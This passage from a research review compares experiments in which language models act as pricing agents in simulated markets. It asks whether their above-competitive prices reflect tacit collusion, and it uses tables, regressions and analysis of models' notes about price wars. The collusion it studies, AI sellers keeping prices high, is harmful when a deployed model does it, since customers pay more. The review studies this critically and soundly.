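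The active Sabiá-3 sellers are an even clearer case of high prices without successful cooperation. One charged about 7.01, close to its best response to the other's price. The other charged 8.90, above the monopoly price, and earned 2,208. It could have earned about 3,600 in a round by cutting its price to about 6.25, if its rival stayed at 7.01. Neves and Bussmann suggest that the model misjudged how strongly customers react to prices. That explanation fits the numbers better than collusion does, because the seller charging 8.90 earned far less than the competitive profit and so gained nothing from the high prices.

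Gemini charged more in Portuguese than in English under both instructions, and the gap reached a dollar for the active sellers. But each row of the table describes a single run that the researchers chose as representative. Two runs with identical instructions can end at different prices, so the gap could be due to chance rather than language. Neves and Bussmann say that separating the models' characteristics from random variation needs further analysis. They put the cost of a 400-round neutral run with Gemini at about 18 cents, so 21 runs, the number Fish and colleagues used for each text, would have cost less than four dollars.

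## Do other models also price above the competitive level?

To test whether high prices were peculiar to GPT-4, researchers have put other models into the same kind of market, with every seller running the same model. Most of the commercial models charged more than the Nash price, although GPT-5 barely did so in one experiment. Several small models earned less than competitive sellers would, some because they priced too low and others because they priced far too high.

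### Seven models in the standard duopoly

In *EconEvals*, Fish and colleagues turned the GPT-4 experiment into a test for comparing models. They kept the duopoly, the three currency scales and the 300 periods, and ran the market 21 times for each of six models and 12 times for a seventh, GPT-4.1. The data are from December 2024 to December 2025, so these models are now old.

A run's score is its price index over the last 50 periods, except that a run scores 0 if its average price is below the Nash price and 1 if it is above the monopoly price. The last column of the table gives the number of runs in which the model, as the only seller, found the best price.

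| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across runs | Best price found alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 |

A score of 0.71 corresponds to a price of about 1.79, and a score of 0.04 to about 1.49, two cents above the Nash price. Runs that ended below the Nash price count as 0, which raises low averages, so GPT-5's score is not evidence that it priced above the competitive level. Claude 4 Sonnet's standard deviation is larger than its average, which suggests that most of its runs ended near the Nash price and a few well above it.

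At all three companies, the newer models scored lower than the older ones. But GPT-5.2, which is newer still, priced higher than GPT-5 in a different setup with more reasoning, so newer models don't necessarily compete harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is hard to interpret because the model failed all three lone-seller runs. Chance could easily explain the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is far too large for that. Fish and colleagues call the results preliminary because long runs with two models are expensive.

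### Four sellers instead of two

Lee tested newer models in a market where high prices are harder to sustain. Four sellers compete under the standard demand formula, which gives a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller earns about 0.08 per potential customer at the Nash price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. The sellers therefore have more to gain from high prices than in the duopoly, but undercutting the monopoly price can also raise a seller's current profit by more, up to 77 per cent rather than 22 per cent.

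Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google, GPT-5-nano from OpenAI and a Flash model from DeepSeek. Lee set the amount of reasoning the models write before answering to the lowest level each company allows, which was "off" for Claude and DeepSeek and "minimal" for the other two. The instructions were a shortened version of P1 that also gave the unit cost and a permitted price range of 0 to 5.

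Each market ran 20 times in September 2026, for 200 periods each time, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run. Lee sorted the runs into five groups. "Near monopoly" means a profit index of at least 0.6, and "partial" means one between 0.15 and 0.6. "Too high" means an average price above 2.35, and "below cost" means one below 0.95. The remaining runs are "near Nash".

| Model | Average price | Price index | Profit index | Near monopoly | Partial | Near Nash | Too high | Below cost |
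|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

Claude and Gemini earned most of the extra profit available at the monopoly price, even with four sellers. The two didn't clearly differ in profit, but each earned more than DeepSeek and GPT-5-nano by a statistically significant margin. The evidence for a difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5-nano is weaker (p = 0.08 after correcting for six comparisons).

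The DeepSeek runs had two different outcomes. In half of them, the sellers undercut each other a cent at a time and ended with prices between 1.21 and 1.43, close to the Nash price. In the other half, prices settled between 1.6 and 2.2. The average price of 1.51 falls between these ranges, so it is not representative of any of the markets.

### When low profits mean high prices

GPT-5-nano had the highest average price of the four models but the lowest profit index, so it would look the most competitive by profit index alone. If all four sellers charged the same price, a profit index of −0.15 could result from a price of either about 1.26, slightly below the Nash price, or about 2.80. In 14 of the 20 GPT-5-nano runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, near the higher figure.

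Lee therefore also calculated consumer surplus, the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. On a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the Nash outcome, it was 0.76 with DeepSeek, 0.21 with Claude, −0.11 with GPT-5-nano and −0.19 with Gemini. With Gemini, customers would have been better off if a single owner had set all four prices. The same may be true with GPT-5-nano, but that figure is less certain because the runs varied so much.

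A price of 3.00 is hard to explain as successful cooperation. If all four sellers charge it, each earns about 0.034, less than half the Nash profit. They would earn nearly six times as much if they all charged 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00 would earn 0.54, about sixteen times what it earned at 3.00.

Some of the Gemini markets still stayed at 3.00. All the sellers in them had opened at that price, and in their notes they described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. Lee reports four such runs, but there were probably only two, because Lee also reports that 18 of the 20 Gemini runs earned substantially more than the Nash profit, which is impossible at 3.00.

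GPT-5-nano's plans contained no profit calculations, only rules about staying close to the rivals' prices. Four sellers who all follow such a rule can end up at almost any price. Lee didn't test the models as lone sellers, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-nano could have found a good price even without rivals.

### Nine models with less information

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared nine models in the standard duopoly. (This is Dohun Lee, not the Jun Yeong Lee of the four-seller study.) Three are commercial, and the other six are smaller models that anyone can download and run. The number in each smaller model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

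The sellers had much less information than under the Fish protocol. Each round, they saw their own last price, the rival's last price and their total profit so far, but no earlier prices or notes. The prompts that Lee and Park print also omit the unit cost, so a model could learn that a price of 0.90 loses money only from a drop in its total profit. Half the runs used Prompt A, which asks for the highest long-run profit. The other half used Prompt B, which adds that a lower price may attract the competitor's customers.

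The score is a profit index averaged over all 300 rounds, but it isn't on the usual scale. Lee and Park print benchmark profits of 0.183 at the Nash price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, whereas the standard duopoly gives 0.223 and 0.337. They appear to have used the printed figures in their scores, because the highest score in any round is 1.161, which is what two sellers would score at the monopoly price with those figures. On the usual scale, two sellers can't score above 1. With the printed figures, two sellers at the Nash price would score about 0.30 instead of 0. The last column of the table converts the scores to the usual scale.

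| Model | Runs | Published score | Profit index on the usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6 | −0.82 | −1.30 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | −0.89 | −1.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 10 | −1.13 | −1.67 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | −2.20 | −2.90 |

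The conversion changes some of the conclusions. Sonnet 4.5 still earned most of the extra profit available at the monopoly price, and GPT-5 still earned more than the Nash profit. But Haiku 4.5 earned close to the Nash profit, and Mistral 7B earned slightly less than the Nash profit despite its positive published score.

The negative scores here mostly mean low prices. Llama certainly priced too low, because it scored below −1.95, the score on the usual scale for sellers who earn nothing. A lower score means a loss, which is possible only at prices below cost. Lee and Park confirm that Llama priced below cost in most of its Prompt B runs. They don't print average prices for the other models, but all nine models scored lower under Prompt B, which encouraged them to cut prices, than under Prompt A. This suggests that their prices were not far too high, since cutting them should then have raised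 profit.

The missing unit cost may explain much of this. Even Haiku 4.5 had rounds with losses as large as those from both sellers charging about 0.23 for a product that cost 1 to make. Lee and Park attribute these rounds to short price wars. But a seller that doesn't know its costs can also make such a loss by trying a low price, so these results are weak evidence that the small models prefer to compete.

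Lee and Park also tested eight of the models in markets with three sellers, where their printed benchmarks are close to the correct values. They report that all three commercial models earned a smaller share of the available profit with a third seller. After the conversion, only Sonnet 4.5's share falls a lot, from 0.79 to about 0.36. GPT-5's share stays at about 0.3, and Haiku 4.5's rises from 0.08 to about 0.2. The three-seller averages come from six runs per model and vary a lot, so they don't show whether adding a seller lowers these models' prices.

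### Models that reason before they answer

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) is a position paper that also reports experiments with reasoning models in the standard duopoly. The prompts follow the Fish protocol but omit the notes, because the researchers found that the models' own reasoning could replace them. The researchers started each market with a round in which both prices were within five cents of the Nash price, to see whether prices would stay there or rise.

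Prices rose above the competitive level with both the main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4. The DeepSeek model is small, and anyone can download it. When the prompt asked it to maximise long-run profit, its average price over 20 runs was 1.67 and its profit index was 0.44 ± 0.14. With GPT-5.4, the average price was 1.55 and the profit index was 0.20 ± 0.16. These averages cover all 300 periods, so they are not directly comparable with scores from the last 50.

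The small model's high prices were not always good for its profits. When the researchers also told it to avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 while its profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, so the lower index did not mean that customers paid less. Adding a description of how cartels work raised the price to 2.07 and reduced the profit index to almost zero. GPT-5.4 charged 1.47, the Nash price, when given the same instructions.

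In another version, the researchers replaced words such as "price" and "profit" with letters, so that the task looked like a mathematics problem. The small model then charged 2.83 on average, just below the maximum price stated in the prompt. Its profit index was −1.31, almost the same as the −1.30 of Qwen-2.5 7B in Lee and Park's experiment, although the prices there were probably too low.

The small model also overcharged when it had no rival. When the researchers told it to maximise profit, it charged 2.14 on average and earned about 72 per cent of the maximum profit. When they told it to maximise demand instead, it charged 1.92 and earned about 88 per cent. A model that charges too much when it is alone may do the same in a duopoly without any expectation of punishment, whereas the position paper treats profits above the Nash level as possible only with collusion.

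Random changes in demand made little difference to the small model's profits. Its profit index was 0.46 when the researchers varied each seller's demand by up to 50 per cent in each period, and 0.44 when they didn't. These shocks were much larger than those in the original GPT-4 experiment. The model's high prices therefore don't depend on a steady relationship between prices and sales.

### Size, reasoning or provider?

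The provider explains little of the spread. In *EconEvals*, OpenAI's models had both the highest score and the lowest, with GPT-4.1 in between.

Among models of known size, larger ones did not consistently earn more. Of the downloadable models in Lee and Park's duopoly, Mistral 7B earned the most, though it was one of the two smallest. Qwen-2.5 32B, the largest, earned less than the 14B and 7B versions of the same model. All three commercial models earned more than the downloadable ones, but they are also newer and were trained differently, and they may have been better at working out the unit cost. Lee's four models were all the cheapest of their kind, yet their profits ranged from near the monopoly level to below the Nash level.

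The effect of reasoning is unclear, because none of the four studies ran the same model with reasoning on and off. Reasoning can't explain much of the spread in Lee's results, since all four models had it set to the minimum. In *EconEvals*, GPT-5 used reasoning and had the lowest score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also used it and scored higher than Claude 4 Sonnet, which did not. DeepSeek's small reasoning model did far better than Qwen-2.5 7B, a model of the same size without reasoning training, but the DeepSeek prompt included the unit cost and a record of past rounds, which the Qwen prompt lacked.

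The setup can affect the results as much as the model does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a profit index of 0.79 with four sellers in Lee's market and 0.08 with two sellers in Lee and Park's, although in theory high prices are harder to sustain with four. Lee's conclusion that the propensity to collude is a fixed characteristic of the model reasonably summarizes the differences within Lee's own setup, but Haiku's results show that a score from one setup may not carry over to another.

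Small samples add to the uncertainty. Lee collected the 20 runs of each market in two batches of ten, a day apart. DeepSeek's average profit index rose from 0.04 in the first batch to 0.43 in the second, while Gemini's fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Neither change is statistically significant, but a researcher with only the first ten DeepSeek runs would have concluded that the model prices competitively.

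Lee and Park ran most models only three times per prompt. If a model is as likely to settle at a high price as near the Nash price, as DeepSeek was in Lee's study, all three runs will have the same outcome one time in four. Longer runs don't solve this problem, because between 89 and 99 per cent of the variation in profits in Lee's four markets was between runs. This means 300 rounds from one run contain little more information about the model than the run's average profit.

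The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Llama is so large that six runs are enough to show they behave differently. The two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, are harder to compare. Under Prompt B, Sonnet's published score was 0.91 and Haiku's was 0.02, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Under Prompt A, the scores were 1.04 and 0.72, but Haiku's three runs varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. The same data can't show whether Haiku earns more than Mistral 7B, or whether it prices above the competitive level in that market.

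## How quickly do prices settle, and do they stay there?

Most of the averages above come from the last 50 periods of a run, so they don't show how prices reached that level or whether they would have stayed there if the run had continued. In two markets with the same average, one price may have climbed slowly from the competitive level, while the other opened far too high and fell only part of the way.

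### Many markets start high and come down

It is natural to picture the sellers starting near the competitive price and working their way up. In Lee's four-seller markets, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05, three of the four models did the opposite:

| Model | Average opening price | Average price in the last 50 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 |
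| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.87 | 2.62 |

All 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. Some of these sellers were in markets that mixed models, but this didn't affect their opening prices because no seller had yet seen a rival's price. DeepSeek's opening prices varied, though 93 per cent of them were above 2.35. Only GPT-5-nano opened below the monopoly price on average, and its prices then rose above that level.

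In the first period a model has only the prompt to go on, which gives a unit cost of 1.00 and a permitted price range of 0 to 5. Claude opened at 2.50, the midpoint of that range, and Gemini opened at 3.00, a round number. A different range or currency scale might have led to different opening prices, but Lee used only one of each.

Whether prices rose or fell to their final level affects how to interpret it. Claude sellers who come down from 2.50 to 1.91 have stopped cutting prices while still well above the competitive level, rather than raising them together. They stopped either because they expected further cuts to backfire or because they were no longer looking for a better price. Prices can also end high without starting high. The GPT-4 sellers of Han and colleagues started at cost, and those in the position paper on reasoning agents started close to the Nash price, yet both groups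 ended above the Nash price.

### How long it takes

Language models settle on prices much faster than older pricing programs do. Bichler and colleagues ran pairs of the older programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Pairs that learned by trial and error from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle at competitive prices, or 68 years at one price change an hour.

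In Lee's markets, the Claude sellers settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 periods. For most models, the runs that settled did so within the first 30 periods, typically with all four sellers charging the same price to the cent. Across all the markets in the study, including the mixed ones, Claude sellers changed their price in 27 per cent of periods up to period 30 and in 3 per cent afterwards. For Gemini sellers, the figure fell from 50 to 8 per cent. DeepSeek sellers still changed their price in 27 per cent of periods after the 30th.

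In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report that prices took much longer to settle. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a downloadable reasoning model, in the standard duopoly. Each seller saw up to 100 past periods, including the rival's prices, and the strategy it had written in the previous period. They prompted each seller to maximise discounted profit and gave it the discount factor as a number. "Patient" sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, and "myopic" sellers had 0, which makes future profit worthless.

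Two patient sellers took 195 periods on average to settle and ended at a price of 1.80. The 195 periods can't be compared directly with Claude's 10 to 15, because Keppo and colleagues treat prices as settled only once they have stayed close together for 100 periods in a row. Prices count as close when no two sellers' prices differ by more than 5 per cent of the lowest price in that period. The 195 periods include those 100, so the sellers' prices came together at around period 96. By the same rule, a Claude market that locked in period 15 would have a settling time of about 114. The gap between the two models is still large, but it is about 80 periods rather than 180.

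In the first 100 periods of one run, one seller opened at 5.00 and then moved between 2.50 and 2.00, while the other opened at 1.80 and stayed between 1.80 and 2.00. After about 75 periods, both settled within a cent of 1.79.

The convergence rule of Keppo and colleagues tests whether sellers' prices are close to each other, and sellers can meet it at a low price as well as a high one. Two myopic sellers met it after 159 periods at an average price of 1.472, almost exactly the Nash price. Two sellers who charged constant prices of 1.60 and 1.80 would never meet it.

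The same model, with the same information about the market, reached the competitive price when future profit didn't count. Its price of 1.80 under the patient instruction is therefore hard to attribute to a failure to account for how undercutting raises short-run profit. Fish and colleagues' vaguer instruction to prefer earlier profit did not bring GPT-4's prices down to the competitive level.

The instruction worked less well with a second model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, in five runs per condition, the discount factor moved prices in the expected direction but too far both times. The patient sellers took 228 periods on average to settle (standard deviation 135), and they settled at 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 24, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn at the Nash price. The myopic sellers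 settled at 1.05, just above cost. A seller maximizing its current-period profit would have raised its price to about 1.33 and more than tripled that profit.

### Adding identical sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient copies of the DeepSeek model. They ran each market size ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run. The table adds the Nash and monopoly prices calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

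| Sellers | Average periods to settle | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Prices took 13 periods longer to settle with a third seller, a small difference that chance could explain. The third seller also didn't lower the price, which rose to the monopoly level for three sellers. That may be partly luck, because this monopoly price is 2.00, a round number that a language model might choose anyway. These markets all used the same currency scale, so a tendency to choose round numbers would not average out.

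The fourth seller had a much larger effect. The markets took more than twice as long to settle, and the price fell below the midpoint between the two benchmarks. Even then, prices still moved, and in one run the four sellers kept changing theirs within a range of about 1.55 to 1.65.

With five sellers, no run settled, but prices still ended above the Nash level on average. The price of 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in period 1,000, so most sellers were charging somewhat more. Keppo and colleagues put it 3 per cent above the competitive level because they compare every market with the Nash price for two sellers. It is 15 per cent above the Nash price for five. Using the Nash price for the actual number of sellers also raises the published figure from 36 to 46 per cent with three sellers, and from 11 to 23 per cent with four.

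Some of the delay comes from the rule itself. An unusual price from any one seller restarts the count, so the rule is harder to meet with more sellers. Suppose each seller has a 1 per cent chance per period of trying an unusual price. Two sellers would then go 100 periods without one 13 per cent of the time, and five sellers less than 1 per cent of the time. Five sellers could therefore charge the same high price in nearly every period and still fail the test.

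The model reasoning that Keppo and colleagues quote suggests that sellers were also less sure of each other when there were more of them. With three sellers, one wrote that a price of 2.00 matched its competitors' strategies and avoided needless changes. With five, the reasoning was mostly about the risk of being undercut. This text may not reflect what determined the price, but it fits the wider spread of prices in the larger markets.

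Prices in Lee's four-seller Claude markets settled within 15 periods, while four DeepSeek sellers took hundreds of periods to agree. The speed of agreement therefore depends on the model or the setup as well as on the number of sellers.

### Settled prices and drifting prices

Lee instead counts a run as settled if at most five of its last 50 periods contain a price change of more than half a cent by any of the four sellers. The last column of the table compares how the 20 runs rank by profit in periods 51 to 100 with how they rank in periods 151 to 200. A value of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same.

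| Model | Settled runs | Periods with a price change, out of the last 50 | Rank correlation of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19 of 20 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek | 14 of 20 | 8.2 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 of 20 | 22.8 | 0.96 |

The result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. If the rule allowed ten periods with changes instead of five, one more run each for Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5-nano would count as settled. DeepSeek's median is only 1, so its average of 8.2 comes from a few markets where prices changed very often.

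A settled price need not be profitable. In Lee's study, the Gemini markets that stayed at their opening price of 3.00 were among the most stable and among the least profitable for sellers. DeepSeek markets that settled near the Nash price also pass the test for stability.

The setup helps explain why a bad price can last, because it gives sellers little reason to change price once the market has settled. Demand has no random element, so after 20 periods without a price change, every row of a seller's table shows the same prices, sales and profit. The table then contains no evidence that another price would earn more, and the seller's only other record is its own short notes. Lee's shortened prompt also leaves out the instruction in P1 and P2 to explore many pricing strategies.

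GPT-5-nano sellers, by contrast, changed their prices readily. They moved a little towards their rivals' prices period after period, so the whole market followed whichever seller had moved last. No GPT-5-nano seller in any market kept the same price from period 31 to the end, but their prices drifted slowly. The rank correlation of 0.96 means that a market with low profits relative to other GPT-5-nano markets in periods 51 to 100 almost always still had relatively low profits 100 periods later.

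Prices can also cycle without settling or drifting away. Bichler and colleagues had three sellers run by Gemini 3 Flash compete in their market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Prices could go up to 0.36, and the competitive range ended at 0.113. The lowest price in the market repeatedly fell towards the competitive range, then rose sharply when the sellers restored a high price. It averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods and swung between about 0.11 and 0.35 over the run.

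Their market with four such sellers also began with several failed attempts at a high price. From period 74, all four charged the maximum of 0.36 and split the profit equally. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the number of sellers, but each market ran only once, so another pair of runs with three and four sellers might reverse the result.

### Are 300 periods enough?

Several other researchers have copied the 300-period runs of Fish and colleagues, so none of these experiments would have detected a collapse in high prices after, say, 400 periods.

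The consultancy Keystone published much longer runs on its blog soon after the release of GPT-5, in *Policing an Invisible Handshake* by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues. They ran the standard duopoly for 3,000 periods, eight times with GPT-4o and eight times with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They followed the Fish protocol and used text P1 almost word for word. The o3-mini sellers reached the competitive price after 500 to 700 periods. GPT-4o took longer, and in some runs it still hadn't reached it after 3,000 periods.

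Bagaria and colleagues report no sustained tacit collusion and suggest that more capable models compete prices down faster. However, they changed both the model and the length of the run, so either could explain the contrast with GPT-4. Their results may not conflict with the earlier ones, because a 300-period experiment would have stopped before the o3-mini sellers reached the competitive price. GPT-4o had the highest average score of the seven models in *EconEvals*, based on periods 251 to 300, and a slow decline in prices after that would fit both studies.

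In the lone-seller tests, o3-mini found the most profitable price within 50 periods in every run, but in the duopoly it took at least ten times as long to reach the competitive price. A duopoly is a harder problem because the rival's price keeps changing, so the delay doesn't prove that the sellers were avoiding competition. But it shows that a model which is good at finding profitable prices can still take hundreds of periods to lower them to the competitive level.

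GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. Bagaria and colleagues give its success rate as a lone seller as 33 per cent, which is impossible with eight runs, so either the count leaves out some runs or the figure is wrong. If the model often failed to find the best price alone, its high prices in the duopoly could also be mistakes. Bagaria and colleagues don't state how many of the eight GPT-4o duopolies stayed above the competitive price, and they describe the evidence as small in scale.

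In Lee's pilot, by contrast, markets of each of the four models ran for 300 periods, and outcomes in periods 151 to 200 were essentially the same as in periods 251 to 300. Lee therefore shortened the main runs to 200 periods. The table cited in support covers those main runs, so readers can't use it to check the pilot's figures.

Even if the pilot's averages match perfectly, they cover only 100 additional periods. Suppose a market at a high price has a 1 in 1,000 chance each period of entering a price war and never recovering. About 10 per cent of markets would collapse within 100 periods, which a small pilot could easily miss, and 95 per cent within 3,000. The results of the pilot and the Keystone runs could therefore both be correct even if they had used the same models.

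The prompts also gave sellers different reasons to change their prices. Keystone's prompt instructed them to explore many pricing strategies, and a seller that keeps exploring will eventually try undercutting its rivals. Lee's prompt had no such instruction, and most Claude and Gemini sellers had almost stopped changing their prices by period 30. High prices may last much longer in markets where no seller experiments.

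Prices sometimes change late in a run. Lee's software could have ended each run as soon as prices settled, but the pilot showed that this would have cut off some runs before a late change. Keppo and colleagues ended their runs once prices settled, so their patient duopolies show that two sellers' prices can stay close together for 100 periods, but not what would have happened next. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues matched a Gemini seller against a program that quickly learned to undercut it, and a high price broke down after about 200 periods. A 200-period run would have missed most or all of the decline.

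There is limited evidence that high prices last beyond 300 periods. Both of Han and colleagues' 800-round GPT-4 markets ended well above the Nash price, and some of Keystone's GPT-4o markets never reached the competitive price in 3,000 rounds. But prices fell in eight o3-mini markets. None of these long runs used a model as recent as those in Lee's study.

A later decline would help customers more if sellers changed their prices more often. With hourly changes, the 600 periods that o3-mini needed would pass in 25 days. With daily changes, customers would pay more than the competitive price for over a year and a half.

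## Is a seller who cuts its price punished?

If sellers keep prices high because they expect to be punished for cutting them, a rival will respond to a price cut by lowering its own price enough to make the cut unprofitable. But a cut would be profitable if the sellers have only stopped looking for a better price.

Researchers have looked for punishment in how sellers' prices move together, in the notes the models write, and in how a rival responds after the experimenter forces a seller to cut its price. Forced cuts provide the best evidence. Of nine language models tested this way as ordinary sellers, only one responded in a way that looks like punishment.

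### Do the sellers' prices move together?

Similar prices are the crudest sign that two sellers in the same market react to each other. In Garra's runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, when one seller's average price over the last 50 periods was high, the other's was usually high too. Garra interprets this as the sellers tracking each other. But the runs used three currency scales, and if both copies of a model favour the same round numbers, both will price high at one scale and low at another, even if neither reacts to the other's price.

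Fish and colleagues looked at how prices moved from one period to the next. They used a regression, which finds the numbers that best fit an equation to the data:

$$p_t = \alpha + \gamma\,p_{t-1} + \delta\,r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $p_t$ is a seller's price in period $t$, $p_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its own and its rival's prices one period earlier, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error term. The constant $\alpha$ differs for each seller in each run, so the estimates reflect how prices move within a market, not differences in price levels between markets.

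The data come from periods 101 to 300 of the GPT-4 duopolies. The researchers divided these into pairs of consecutive periods and alternated between the two sellers, which gave 2,100 observations for each instruction text. Standard errors are in brackets:

| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of own last price ($\gamma$) | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |
| Effect of rival's last price ($\delta$) | 0.103 (0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |

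A positive $\delta$ means that a seller tends to lower or raise its price after its rival does the same. A positive $\gamma$ means that such a change fades gradually. Both effects are larger under P1, the text that led to higher prices. Under P2, the effect of the rival's price is small and only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

Suppose a rival cuts its price by 0.20, or 20 cents on the first currency scale. Under P1, the equation predicts that the seller will charge 0.103 × 20 = 2.1 cents less in the next period. If the rival then returns to its old price, the seller's own lower price still has an effect, and in the following period it charges 0.484 × 2.1 = 1.0 cent less than it would have without the cut. If the rival stays at the lower price, the effects add up. The table shows the predicted price reduction in cents:

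| Periods after the cut | P1, rival returns | P1, rival stays low | P2, rival returns | P2, rival stays low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments that fade over several periods. But it would be far too weak as a punishment. A seller that cut its price from 1.925 to 1.725 for one period would gain about 6.9 in profit. If the rival then followed the P1 pattern, its slightly lower prices would cost the first seller only about 2.0 in total. A seller that stayed at 1.725 would do even better, because the rival would eventually come down by only 4 cents and the seller would earn about 39 in every period, compared with 33.75 at the monopoly price.

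These sums assume that GPT-4 would respond to a large cut in the same proportion as it does to ordinary price movements. It might respond much more strongly, but the regression can't show whether it would.

### How much would any profit-maximising seller follow?

A seller that cares only about the current period also follows a rival's price cut, because the cut lowers the seller's best response. If the rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, for example, the seller's best response falls from 1.66 to 1.55, roughly 0.4 of the rival's cut.

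Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculated this baseline for a range of prices and cuts. A seller that always charges its best response lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times a rival's cut. GPT-4's figure of 0.103 under P1 and its long-run response of 0.20 to a lasting cut are both well below that range.

The regression measures the average response to all ordinary price movements, up or down, controlling for the seller's own last price, whereas the baseline is the change in the best response after one particular cut. Still, a positive coefficient is weak evidence of punishment, because sellers with no interest in future profits would also have followed each other's prices, if anything more closely than GPT-4's sellers did.

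Tran and Yu also ran the regression on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, under the Fish protocol. When they told it to maximise only the current period's profit, which gave it no reason to punish, the effect of the rival's last price was 0.21, twice GPT-4's. The effect was only 0.07 when they told it to maximise long-run profit.

With more reasoning, the same model had a coefficient of 0.11, almost exactly GPT-4's. Yet when the researchers forced one seller to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other lowered its own price by only 0.05 times as much, with a margin of error of 0.18. A model can therefore produce GPT-4's regression result even if it responds to an actual price cut no more strongly than a best-responding seller would.

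### What do the models write about price wars?

A seller may keep its price high because it expects a cut to start a price war, whether or not the rival would actually respond that way. To look for such expectations, Fish and colleagues split the PLANS files from the 42 GPT-4 duopolies into 88,419 sentences. Only 239, about one in 370, contained "price war" or "pricing war".

A sentence that mentions a price war might be a plan to avoid one or to start one. To tell the difference, the researchers used a program that turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each of the 239 sentences with four reference sentences about avoiding a price war and four about starting one, and found that 221 were closer to those about avoiding one.

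About 60 per cent of those 221 sentences came from P1 runs, although P1 runs produced slightly less than half of all sentences. The method correctly classified all 14 sentences used to check it, but eight were the reference sentences themselves, so only the other six were a real test.

Worries about price wars are too rare in the notes to explain much by themselves. The 42 runs produced 25,200 versions of the PLANS file, and at most about one version in 105 mentions a price war. How often a model writes about price wars is also a poor predictor of its prices. When Fish and colleagues changed P2 to say that earlier profit is preferable, the plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, but the average price hardly changed.

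Lee found an even larger mismatch among newer models. DeepSeek sellers used the phrase "price war" in their notes in 53 per cent of periods and Claude sellers in 4 per cent, yet prices were much higher in all-Claude markets than in all-DeepSeek ones. The word counts also include markets that mixed models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Changing the notes to see whether the price changes

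Fish and colleagues then tested whether the content of the notes affects prices, using a method they call implantation. The software can resume a finished run from any point with something changed. They returned to the start of a period, replaced one seller's plans with a single sentence, erased its insights, and had the model choose its price again. They then compared the new price with the one the model had originally set in that period.

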